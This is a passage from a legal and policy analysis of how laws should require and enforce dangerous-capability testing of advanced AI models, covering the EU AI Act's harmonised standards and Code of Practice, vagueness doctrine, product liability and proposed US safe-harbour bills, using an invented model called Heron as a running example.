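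European authorities have nevertheless enforced open-ended technical duties for years. The EU's data protection law requires companies to secure personal data, taking into account the "state of the art" and the cost. In 2020 Britain's data protection authority fined British Airways £20 million under that law, after hackers obtained the data of more than 400,000 customers. The authority pointed to well-known measures the airline could have used, such as a second login check for remote users, so it did not need to argue about the forefront of security research. It had announced a year earlier that it intended to fine the airline £183 million, but it reduced the amount after hearing the airline's case and considering the effects of the pandemic.

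### How Clause B and the Code would fare

Clause B would probably survive an American challenge to the clause as a whole, provided the penalties were civil. Some testing falls below any plausible reading of "state of the art", and a developer that asked Heron three questions and declared it harmless would know that it had not complied. The Supreme Court said in *Johnson* that one clear example does not automatically save a law, but courts usually try to interpret an unclear phrase more narrowly before striking it down. A judge could read Clause B as requiring at least the techniques that competent testers generally know.

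If breaching Clause B were a crime that required no knowledge, *Connally* would be a serious threat to the clause. Clause B is uncertain in two places, as Oklahoma's wage law was. "State of the art" could mean the practice of most laboratories or of the best one, and "dangerous capabilities" has no clearer boundary than "locality" did. A developer challenging the duty would have the best hope of getting around *Boyce* by showing that it had looked for better methods and found none.

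In Europe, Clause B would probably pass too, since the courts accept general wording where the subject keeps changing. Germany's Constitutional Court accepted much the same argument about nuclear safety in *Kalkar*. The courts would be less certain to uphold a particular fine. The Commission could easily justify a fine over the refusals, because a careful professional would have noticed them. To justify one over the 50 million tokens, it would need to show that the developer could have known at the time that testing with a smaller budget would miss much of what Heron could do.

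The Code's examples and minimum requirements make it clearer than Clause B in most respects, and signatories have chosen to accept its wording. However, the Code demands more than best practice, which makes the problem of notice worse in one way. Wyndham and British Airways could have looked at what careful companies normally did, but a developer under the Code may have to match cutting-edge work that a rival has not published.

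A court would therefore find it easier to uphold a fine for missing one of the Code's minimum requirements than for falling short of the forefront. The Commission might do best to begin with cases about the minimum requirements, because starting with a dispute over token budgets would mean asking judges to accept the vaguest part of the duty before they had seen the clear part work.

### Drafting an open duty that is easier to defend

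Lawmakers can reduce both problems without fixing every detail of the tests. The additions in this table help in different ways.

| Addition | Effect on notice | Effect on officials' power | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published guidance | Large, if it covers amounts as well as techniques | Makes it harder to treat similar companies differently | Needs regular revision |
| Examples in the law | Shows what kind of work is required | Small, unless some examples are compulsory | Doesn't show how much work is enough |
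| Advance consultation | Large for the company that asks | Can increase it, if the answers are private | Slow answers delay releases |
| Warning before a fine | Removes surprise about the fine | Forces officials to name the defect | The first failure may go unpunished |
| Knowledge requirement | Protects honest mistakes | Small | Can reward ignorance |

Guidance can be much shorter than a testing protocol. A regulator might publish ten invented cases and say whether the testing in each was adequate. One case could describe a model that refused 30 of 100 tasks, and another a model whose score was still rising when it ran out of tokens. Developers would learn what testing the regulator considers adequate, and a court could ask why the regulator had treated a real company more harshly than the matching example.

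Naming an amount in advance removes still more doubt. In 1935, Congress required the Department of Labor to determine prevailing wages for federal building projects before contractors bid, so contractors no longer had to work out the rates themselves, as the bridge builder in *Connally* had to. A testing regulator could similarly announce each January the minimum token budget for that year's hacking tests, while leaving the rest of the duty open.

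Advance consultation is useful because a developer can describe its plan and ask whether anything is missing. The regulator should publish the substance of its replies, without trade secrets or dangerous details, so that newcomers can use them too. It should also have a deadline for replying, since a developer can't hold up a release for six months waiting for an answer.

A warning gives a developer actual notice of what the regulator wants. The AI Act already requires the Commission to send preliminary findings before it imposes a fine, but this does not give the developer a chance to avoid the fine by correcting its testing. A general right to a second chance would encourage developers to do little until they received a warning. It also would not help once somebody had published a dangerous model for anyone to download. A sensible compromise would allow a second chance for honest disagreements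 about technique, but not for skipped tests or concealed results.

If a knowledge requirement makes the regulator prove that a developer *knew* its testing was below the state of the art, the developer could protect itself by never testing its model with a second scaffold. The Supreme Court avoided this problem in *Boyce* by treating a carrier that wilfully neglected to look for a safer route as if it had known of one. A testing law could likewise cover a developer that knew of a serious gap in its tests or deliberately avoided finding out. Even this requirement would not restrain officials much, because they could still choose which careless developers to pursue.

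An invented revision of Clause B could combine several of these additions:

> Clause B, revised (invented): Before release, the developer shall test the model for the capabilities listed in Annex 2. It shall use any elicitation technique that a competent tester would expect to raise the results substantially, if the technique was publicly documented at least 90 days before testing began or the developer already used it. It shall investigate refusals and software faults. The regulator shall answer written questions within 30 days and publish its answers. It may fine a developer only if the developer knew of a serious gap in its testing, deliberately avoided finding out about one, or failed to correct a gap within 30 days of a warning.

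Under this version, the refusals would still be a breach, and the regulator could fine Heron's developer immediately if its staff had seen them and done nothing about them. The institute's new scaffold would not count if nobody had documented it before the tests. The 50 million tokens would count if researchers had published, at least 90 days earlier, results showing the benefit. The developer could read those results, unlike the bridge builder in *Connally*, who could not read other employers' payrolls.

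The drawback of the 90 days is that a criminal can use a new technique on the day it appears. A regulator could shorten the period for an especially dangerous technique by notifying every developer directly. The revised clause is still a standard, because "competent tester" and "substantially" are open to interpretation. But the parties would mostly argue about published evidence and the developer's own records, which a judge can examine.

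## How a presumption of conformity joins a detailed specification to an open duty

Even under the revised Clause B, a developer has to judge what a competent tester would expect. EU product law can give companies a more definite answer while keeping the open duty. A standards body writes a detailed technical standard, and under the presumption of conformity, authorities must assume that a company following it meets the legal duty unless they can show otherwise. In Kaplow's terms, the technical standard is a rule that companies can choose to follow, and the legal duty is an open-ended standard that still applies to all of them.

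### How a technical standard gets its legal effect

The EU has regulated many products this way since 1985. The legislature sets "essential requirements", for example that a machine must not injure its operator, and leaves the technical details to harmonised standards. EN 18286, the first harmonised standard to take effect under the AI Act, went through these steps:

1. The Act states a general requirement. Under Article 17, providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, need a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products.
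2. The Commission asks for a technical standard. In May 2023 it sent its first request for AI standards to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. It replaced this with a revised request in 2025.
3. Experts write a draft in JTC 21, a joint committee of the two organisations, and outsiders can comment on it. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* dates the start of this public enquiry to October 30, 2025.
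4. CEN and CENELEC approve the text. They did so on July 12, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.
5. The Commission checks the text against the law and publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. EN 18286 took effect on October 14, 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that providers who follow it now benefit from a presumption that they comply with Article 17.

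EN 18286 is voluntary. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies may demonstrate compliance in other ways, and that those that use a harmonised standard remain fully responsible for meeting the legal requirement behind it. The advantage of following a harmonised standard is procedural, because public authorities then have to disprove conformity, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

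An authority could show that the company skipped part of the harmonised standard, or that the standard doesn't cover the requirement in dispute. It could also accept that the company followed every clause but try to prove that the result still falls short of the law. That would be hard, because the authority would be arguing against a document the Commission had approved.

Under Article 11 of the EU's 2012 standardisation regulation, a member state or the European Parliament can also object that a harmonised standard itself does not fully satisfy the law. The Commission must then decide whether to keep the standard's reference in the Official Journal, restrict it or withdraw it. Researchers and citizens can't start this procedure, so an academic who found a gap in a testing standard would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to object.

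### Three positions under the AI Act

*Article 40*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, makes the presumption available for the testing of advanced models. The presumption covers general-purpose models that conform to harmonised standards, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". A harmonised standard for hacking tests would therefore give a developer no presumption about its biology tests.

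Under Article 41, the Commission can write the details itself in "common specifications", but only if it has requested a harmonised standard and failed to get a suitable one. General-purpose models that follow these specifications are also presumed to conform (text reproduced by Springlex, 2024). A developer who departs from them has to justify that its own solution is at least equivalent, so they are less voluntary than a harmonised standard.

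Article 55(2) deals specifically with the most advanced models. It leaves their developers in one of three positions:

| What the developer follows | Legal effect | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| A harmonised standard | Presumption of conformity, as far as the text covers the duty | That it followed the text |
| The Code of Practice | A recognised means of demonstrating compliance | That it kept its commitments |
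| Neither | None | That its own methods are an adequate alternative |

The Commission has to prove a breach before it can fine any developer. But a developer who follows neither document must first persuade the Commission that its approach is adequate, and a poor explanation would give the Commission part of its case.

The Code does not give its signatories a presumption of conformity, although some commentators write that it does. Under Article 55(2), developers may rely on a code "to demonstrate compliance", whereas following a harmonised standard "grants" them the presumption. The European Commission reads the Act the same way and calls the presumption "unique to harmonised standards", although common specifications also grant it. The Code's statement that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" would be true even if the Code gave a presumption, because authorities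 can rebut a presumption.

Article 56, which governs codes of practice, does not create a presumption either. Its 2024 version let the Commission give a code "general validity" throughout the EU by a formal legal act, but the Commission's approval of the Code in 2025 was only an opinion. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found that the Code adequately covers Articles 53 and 55. A signatory that kept every commitment would be in a strong position, since the Commission would have to explain why a code it had found adequate was not enough.

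A presumption of conformity would add little here. To benefit from it, a developer would have to show that it had followed the Code, which requires state-of-the-art elicitation, so the parties would still argue about whether the developer's elicitation was state of the art. A presumption is valuable only if the document behind it is specific enough for a developer to prove that it complied.

Article 55(2) lets developers rely on a code only "until a harmonised standard is published". It has no rule for a first standard that covers only hacking tests. The sensible reading is that developers could still rely on the Code for everything else.

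### A late specification can delay the duty

Developers can't use the first of these positions yet, because no harmonised standard for evaluating general-purpose models exists, and the Commission does not appear to have requested one. The ten subjects of its current request, which include risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity, all concern high-risk systems. EN 18286 supports Article 17, which also applies only to those systems. The Commission also can't write common specifications for model testing under Article 41 until it has asked for a harmonised standard. For now, the leading developers have to choose between the Code and their own methods.

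The high-risk standards show how long the wait could be. The Commission's first request set a deadline of April 30, 2025. When the Commission reviewed the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the documents fitted together. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

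The delay led the EU to postpone the legal duties. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commission vice-president, wanted standards and guidelines in place before the high-risk rules applied. The legislature agreed in 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring will now apply from December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts will apply from August 2, 2028, a year late. The amending regulation cites both late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The new dates are fixed, so further delays in the standards won't automatically postpone the duties.

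Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that essential requirements are supposed to be precise enough for companies and authorities to assess compliance without a harmonised standard, so in principle the EU shouldn't have needed to wait for one. In practice, once companies expect a detailed specification, its absence becomes an argument against enforcing the open duty. The testing duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates, and one plausible reason is that the Code, finished in less than a year, was available.

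### When a better elicitation method appears

In this invented case, the Commission cites a harmonised standard for hacking tests in the Official Journal in January 2029. It requires developers to remove refusals, use a particular scaffold and allow 10 million tokens per attempt. In March, researchers publish a better scaffold and show that scores keep rising as the allowance increases to 50 million tokens. Heron's developer follows the harmonised standard exactly in June. Heron solves 40 of the 100 tasks, fewer than the 50 that would trigger extra safeguards, and the developer releases Heron without them. A government institute then tests Heron with the March method, and it solves 64.

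The developer starts with the presumption of conformity, so it can produce its logs to show that it followed the text, and the Commission has to prove that the testing was inadequate. The Commission's best argument is that Article 55 requires protocols "reflecting the state of the art". The March paper and the institute's result are good evidence that the harmonised standard no longer met that requirement by June. The developer would reply that the Commission had approved the text five months earlier and had not withdrawn it.

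Even if the Commission won that argument, it might not obtain a fine, because it would also have to show negligence. A court would probably hesitate to call a developer negligent for following a document the Commission had just approved. The court might decide differently if the developer's engineers had tried the new scaffold, seen a score of 64 and left that score out of their report.

The Commission could still act on Heron itself despite the presumption. Under Articles 92 and 93 of the Act, it can evaluate a model and, if the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concerns about systemic risk, require the developer to reduce the risk. It could therefore demand safeguards without first proving that the developer had tested badly.

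With no harmonised standard in force, a developer that had signed the Code could not rely on the figure of 10 million. It would have to explain why it had not used a method that researchers had published three months earlier. A developer following neither document would have to explain the same omission and show that its overall approach was adequate.

Other developers could keep using the old method until somebody changed the harmonised standard. A government could object, but the 2012 regulation sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. Withdrawing the reference would also remove the presumption for the sound parts of the text. A better option would be to restrict the reference so that the presumption no longer covered the scaffold and token budget.

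A new edition would take longer. EN 18286 took almost a year to go from public enquiry to the Official Journal, and the enquiry came more than two years after the Commission's first request. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that developing a technical standard takes six years on average, which the Commission wants to reduce to four. A revision may be quicker than a new text, but even four years is more than three times as long as FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted. The proposal would also let companies use interim drafts to support their claims of conformity, which might help more with elicitation than shortening the average would.

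JTC 21 could try to prevent the problem by requiring 10 million tokens "or more, if published evidence shows that scores are still rising". This would keep the text current for longer, but it would bring back some of the uncertainty that developers hoped to avoid by following the text.

### Private authors of public rules

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, yet the standards they write can determine whether a company has complied with the law. The EU's Court of Justice considered the status of such standards in *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14, 2016). An Irish builder had bought crushed stone for a youth centre in Dublin, and the building cracked. An Irish court hearing the dispute asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the harmonised standard for such stone.

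The Court held that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published a reference to it. The Court relied partly on the Commission's control over the process. The Commission requests the standard, monitors its drafting and decides whether to give it legal effect.

The extent of this control is debatable. In reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the work in detail but said it has no power to interfere with the technical content if the text meets the law's objectives. Seven of its officials observe JTC 21 but do not take part in the drafting.

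The Commission's main power is to refuse a standard. It has already decided that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, is unsuitable for the Act's quality management duty, partly because it defines "risk" differently. The Commission also approves a particular edition of a standard, as US federal agencies do, so a private committee can't change the content of the presumption on its own. These safeguards are real, but comparing two definitions of risk is easier than deciding whether testing on 10 million tokens is enough. To judge a testing standard properly, the Commission would need staff who can run the tests.

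Public access is also a problem, because standards bodies sell their documents. The Commission refused to give two nonprofit organisations copies of four harmonised standards, three of them on toy safety, in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P, 2024), the Court of Justice overturned the refusal. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because the standards were part of EU law and people need to be able to find out what the law is.

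If a harmonised standard contained the hacking tasks used to test models, anyone could ask to read them, including developers who wanted to train their models on them. JTC 21 could instead describe how to build and run a test and leave the tasks to a regulator, but the standard would then specify less of the test.

The Commission argues that the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, because none of these has legal effect. The public gains a right to read the text only after the committee has made the important choices. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about this secrecy. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness.

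### Who writes the drafts

The same complaint alleges that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. The European Commission replies that, according to a 2025 questionnaire, civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts make up more than half of JTC 21's experts. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the results are on a platform for participants and the Commission admits that it has no official statistics. Headcount is also a poor measure of influence, since an engineer whose employer pays for a year of committee work can probably shape a draft more than a volunteer who attends a few meetings.

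Public money reduces this imbalance. The EU gives the consumer organisation ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for its standardisation work, which has to cover every kind of product. A body representing small businesses leads the JTC 21 group responsible for the standards on quality management and risk management.

Corporate Europe Observatory wants CEN and CENELEC to adopt rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replies that this would exclude AI companies and their technical knowledge. Standards for elicitation would suffer without that knowledge. But so few companies are subject to the testing duties that almost every industry expert on token budgets would work for one that would gain from a low required budget. Independent testers would have to balance these experts, and someone would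 have to pay the testers for their time.

### Procedures without a level

A detailed harmonised standard can still leave open how much is enough. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues studied the AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". They expect the planned harmonised standard on accuracy to explain how companies should choose, measure and document their metrics, but to leave the acceptable error rate to each company. Standards bodies usually avoid contested value judgements, and scientists don't agree on error rates that would suit every use.

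Their example is an app that looks for skin cancer. Because melanoma is rare, a program that always answered "no melanoma" would be right about nearly everyone in the general population. A careful procedure would expose this problem, but someone would still have to decide how many missed cancers are acceptable.

A harmonised standard for elicitation could have the same gap. It might require developers to choose a token budget, write down their reasons and get a senior manager's approval. Heron's developer could do all this with a budget of 1 million tokens, and the authorities might then have to presume that 1 million was enough.

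Under Article 40, whether the presumption applies depends on what the harmonised standard "covers". The Commission could argue that a procedure for choosing a budget doesn't cover the level of testing that Article 55 requires, so there is no presumption about the level. The developer could argue that the procedure is how the standard settles the level. According to the European Commission, each harmonised standard it cites for the Act will have an annex matching its clauses to the Act's requirements. The drafters could prevent this dispute by stating in the annex that the presumption does not extend to the amount of testing.

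The Commission's checklist for reviewing harmonised standards would make it hard to write one that sets the amount of testing. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Both conditions favour fixed tasks and budgets, which go out of date fastest. Requirements should also concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. Read literally, this condition would rule out requiring skilled testers or 20 days of work. The Commission evidently doesn't apply it to every standard, since EN 18286 is entirely about how companies organise themselves.

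Routine parts of testing, such as record-keeping, would fit the checklist more easily. A harmonised standard limited to these would give developers a presumption of conformity on the points they can prove from their records. The Commission would still have to judge directly under Article 55 whether a developer had tried hard enough.

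## Whether passing a required test protects a developer from liability

A presumption of conformity helps a developer with regulators. Someone who is harmed can also sue the developer for compensation, and the court then has to decide how much weight to give the passed test.

In this version of the Heron case, a law like Clause A applies, and the developer runs every required test as the annex prescribes. Heron solves 22 of the 100 hacking tasks, so the developer releases it without extra safeguards. Three months earlier, researchers had published a scaffold and a token budget with which Heron would have solved 64. A criminal uses Heron to shut down a hospital's computers, a patient dies, and her family sues the developer for negligence. The family can prove that the extra safeguards would have stopped the attack, so the only dispute is whether the developer should have tested more thoroughly.

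| Legal effect of passing the tests | What the family must show about the testing | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | A careful developer would have used the published method | The family may win, though the passed tests count against it |
| Presumption of due care | The same, with enough evidence to overcome the presumption | Depends on how much evidence the law demands |
| Full safe harbour | Nothing it could show would help | The developer wins |

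The presumption may change less than its name suggests. Anyone who sues for negligence already has to prove carelessness, so the family would need evidence about the published method even if the tests were only a minimum requirement. A presumption makes a real difference if the law requires unusually strong evidence or limits what the evidence must prove.

Under a Texas statute on defective products, courts presume that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met the mandatory federal safety standard for the risk in question. The injured person can overcome this presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate to protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented information relevant to the government's assessment of the standard. Heron's family would have a good chance on the first ground, because the published results show how much the required tests missed.

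### Compliance as evidence in American courts

Unless a statute says otherwise, American courts usually treat compliance with a regulation as evidence of care, but not as conclusive proof. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises judge-made law in its Restatements, which do not bind courts but often persuade them. Under section 288C of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a company that complied with a regulation can still be negligent if a reasonable person would have taken more precautions. Under section 4(b) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a product that complied with a safety regulation can likewise still be defective.

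Violating a safety regulation affects liability much more than complying with one does. Under section 4(a), a product that violates a safety regulation is defective with respect to the risks the regulation was meant to reduce. Skipping a required test can therefore hurt a developer more than passing it helps.

According to the commentary to section 4, compliance can occasionally be conclusive. A judge may end the case if the regulation is recent, deals with the very issue in dispute, and came from a thorough, fair and expert process. Heron's developer could use this argument for the token budget, since the lawmaker considered budgets and chose 10 million. The argument would be weaker for the scaffold, because Clause A has no term about scaffolds.

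The developer might also argue that none of its rivals tested more thoroughly. *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) is the classic American case against that defence. Two tugs were towing coal barges in 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. Weather broadcasts had warned of the gale, but neither tug had a working radio, and only one tug company routinely supplied radios. Judge Learned Hand nevertheless held the tugs' owner responsible. He accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device.

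Rerunning 100 tasks with more tokens costs little compared with the harm from an attack on a hospital, just as a radio cost little compared with two barges of coal. But radios were proven technology by 1928, while the better scaffold had been public for only three months, so a jury could reasonably find for either side.

### When federal law blocks the suit

Negligence law in the United States is mostly state law, and federal law overrides conflicting state law under a doctrine called preemption. Posner (2010), in *Regulation (Agencies) versus Litigation (Courts)*, writes that the closest thing to purely administrative regulation is a system in which complying with a federal rule bars a later lawsuit.

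*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) shows how a regulator's approval can protect a manufacturer from liability. A balloon catheter made by Medtronic burst while a doctor was using it to widen Charles Riegel's artery. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter before it went on sale, and a federal statute prohibits states from adding safety requirements for medical devices. The Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that a jury's finding of negligence would amount to such a requirement, so the suit against Medtronic failed. Riegel could still have sued over a breach of the FDA's own requirements.

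The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application of this kind. In 1996 the Court had allowed suits over devices that went through a simpler procedure, which took about 20 hours and mainly checked whether a device resembled one already on sale.

*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) reached the opposite result. Diana Levine lost her forearm after a clinic injected Wyeth's anti-nausea drug and some of it reached an artery. The FDA had approved the drug's label, which warned of this danger but did not prohibit the method of injection. The Court upheld Levine's award six to three. The federal drug statute had no clause blocking such suits, and Wyeth could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA. The Court also noted that drug companies know more about their products than the FDA does, especially once patients are using them.

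If Clause A were a federal law, Heron's family would be in much the same position as Levine, because the developer was free to test more. Congress could block such suits with a clause like the one in *Riegel*. But the FDA had examined Riegel's catheter closely, and a regulator's having read a developer's account of its own tests would be a much weaker reason to block suits.

### The EU's new product liability law

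Under EU product liability law, an injured person has to prove that a defective product caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends this to software, for products first placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that one of the Directive's recitals treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. Member states have to write the Directive into national law, and by August 2026 only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* by Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025).

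Under Article 11(1)(d), the EU's regulatory compliance defence, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the defect "is due to compliance of the product with legal requirements". The law itself must have caused the defect, so passing a required test is not enough. The defence might work if a statute had forced the developer to let every user switch off a filter that would have stopped the attack. Clause A did not prevent Heron's developer from testing more or adding safeguards, so the defence would fail.

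Another defence applies if the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This would also fail, because researchers had already published the method. The defence also refers to the period when the manufacturer still controls the product, so a developer that still hosts and updates a model may have to keep up with methods published after release. Member states can choose whether to keep this defence. Freeman and colleagues list nine that have chosen to keep it, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, while Finland's draft law leaves it out.

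Under Article 10(2)(b) of the Directive, courts presume that a product is defective if it does not comply with mandatory safety requirements meant to protect against the kind of damage that occurred. The manufacturer can rebut this presumption, but the Directive does not presume that a compliant product is safe. It is unclear whether skipping a required test would trigger the presumption of defectiveness, because a developer could argue that a testing duty governs what a company does, while Article 10 refers to requirements that the *product* must meet.

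If the family in the Heron case made a plausible claim, the court could also order the developer to disclose its test logs. A criminal's contribution to the death would not reduce the developer's liability. But the hospital couldn't use the Directive to claim for its computers, because only natural persons can claim.

The family would probably find it hardest to show that Heron was defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or "a person is entitled to expect", and a court would have to decide what a hospital patient is entitled to expect of a model that someone else misuses. A member state couldn't end such disputes by protecting every developer that passed a test, because Article 15 bars national law from limiting or excluding liability under the Directive.

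### How California's SB 813 lost its liability shield

California's SB 813 began as something close to a full safe harbour. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses the March 2025 version, under which the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certification at the time of the injury would have been an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even if the person suing proves everything else. The defence would have applied to claims for personal injury and property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

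If such a body had certified Heron, the patient's family would have lost even if they proved the developer was reckless. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software and puts the cars on the road anyway. The family of a pedestrian killed by one of the cars couldn't have recovered damages from the company or the developer. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies.

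In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care that protected only developers. Admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption would have overcome it. Heron's family could probably have rebutted it with the published paper.

The final act, which the governor signed on September 9, 2026, contains neither form of protection. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) provides that an audit under the act's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, which is essentially the position in section 288C. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, had opposed the original bill, arguing that courts could already consider a certificate as evidence. Audits are voluntary, and a state agency has until January 1, 2028, to set the criteria for designating auditors.

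### Congress, Illinois and Texas

The U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, is still a bill. As introduced in the Senate in June 2025, it would protect developers from liability for errors their products make when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses them to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish the instructions that shape the product's behaviour and how it evaluated the product, and tell professionals about the product's known weaknesses. The protection would not cover recklessness.

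The bill sets no required level of testing, although the published description must be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers. It wouldn't affect the Heron case, because the criminal was not a licensed professional serving a client. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* listed the bill as still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027.

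Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would protect a developer from liability for a critical harm if the developer published and followed a safety protocol, published a report on its tests, and did not act intentionally or recklessly. The bill defines a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a model caused or enabled. The model must have done so through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through conduct that had no meaningful human involvement and would be a crime if a person did it.

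Heron's developer would get no protection under the Illinois General Assembly bill, because one patient died and a human directed the attack. If Heron had instead attacked hospitals on its own and 100 patients had died, the developer could avoid liability for ordinary carelessness by showing that it had followed its own protocol, even a weak one. The bill requires a summary of the testing procedures but sets no minimum for them. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's requirements under Article 56, or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models, if it had a similar protocol.

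OpenAI backed the bill (Tolomia, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, 2026). In Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026), Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project says the bill has little chance of passing and cites his group's poll, in which 90% of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. An opponent of the bill commissioned that poll, and asking about "exempting" companies encourages people to say no. On May 22, 2026, the state senate sent the bill back to the committee that assigns bills (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026), and BillTrack50 still listed it in committee in July.

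The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 1, 2026, mainly bans intentional misuse, such as developing an AI system to incite crime. Only the state's attorney general can enforce most of it. The act presumes that a company used reasonable care, and a company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing, including adversarial testing.

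This defence encourages thorough testing because it rewards a developer for finding a problem, whereas a safe harbour for passed tests encourages developers to stop once they pass. The defence does not require the developer to fix what it finds. A separate provision gives companies 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue.

According to DLA Piper (2025), substantially complying with a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, is enough on its own to qualify for a safe harbour. The statute's wording seems narrower. It lists compliance as a condition for relying on an internal review that uncovered the violation, so a company that follows the framework but finds no violation may get no protection. Heron's family wouldn't face this defence, because it applies only when the attorney general seeks a penalty or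 an injunction.

### What a safe harbour does to the incentive to test

Posner gives the main economic argument for letting people sue a company that complied with an inadequate regulation. The suit compensates the injured person and gives the company a reason to take more precautions than the regulation requires. A full safe harbour removes that reason, but this does no harm if the regulator has already required the right amount of care.

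In the earlier invented example, a day of testing costs 1, and each further day prevents harm worth 100 divided by the number of days already done, so the best amount is 100 days. Suppose the regulator requires fewer than 100 days and the developer tests only to avoid liability. Under a full safe harbour, the developer stops at the required number, and society's net loss is the harm that the remaining days up to 100 would have prevented, minus their cost.

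| Days the law requires | Loss from stopping there |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0 |
| 90 | 0.5 |
| 60 | 11 |
| 40 | 32 |
| 20 | 81 |

A small mistake by the regulator in setting the required amount of testing does little harm, because the last few days of testing are worth barely more than they cost. The loss grows quickly as the mistake gets larger. A safe harbour can therefore work if the regulator sets the requirement reasonably close to the right amount.

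Open-ended liability can lead a developer to test more than necessary. In the earlier example where enforcement was certain, the developer did 124 days of testing when the regulator was fairly predictable and 167 when it was very unpredictable. The unnecessary days wasted about 2.5 and 16 respectively, in the example's units. A safe harbour at 60 days would be better than very unpredictable liability but worse than fairly predictable liability, while one at 40 days would be worse than both. Including legal costs would shift the comparison somewhat towards the safe harbour.

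Regulators will find it hard to set the right level of required testing for AI models, because they know less than the developers and tests quickly become outdated. A safe harbour, which protects developers from liability if they pass the required test, also gives them little reason to act on what they know.

A safe harbour also makes the regulator a more attractive target for lobbying. Posner argues that an interest group gains more from capturing an agency when it doesn't also have to win over the courts. If meeting a 40-day testing requirement also ends all liability, a developer gains much more by persuading the regulator to require 40 days instead of 100.

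The incentive from liability is weakest for the worst disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it has. A developer worth $1 billion loses everything whether it causes $1 billion of damage or $50 billion. Posner therefore favours regulation in advance for activities that could cause catastrophic injury. On this reasoning, a safe harbour gives up less deterrence for the largest harms, but preventing them then depends almost entirely on the required tests. SB 3444 would have reduced liability for those harms without requiring any particular level of testing.

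### The case for predictability and innovation

Supporters of safe harbours reply that a company can't plan around a jury's opinion of a technical dispute. Senator Cynthia Lummis, who introduced the RISE Act, argues in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that predictable standards encourage safer development. She says the bill doesn't give blanket immunity, because developers would have to disclose more about their products.

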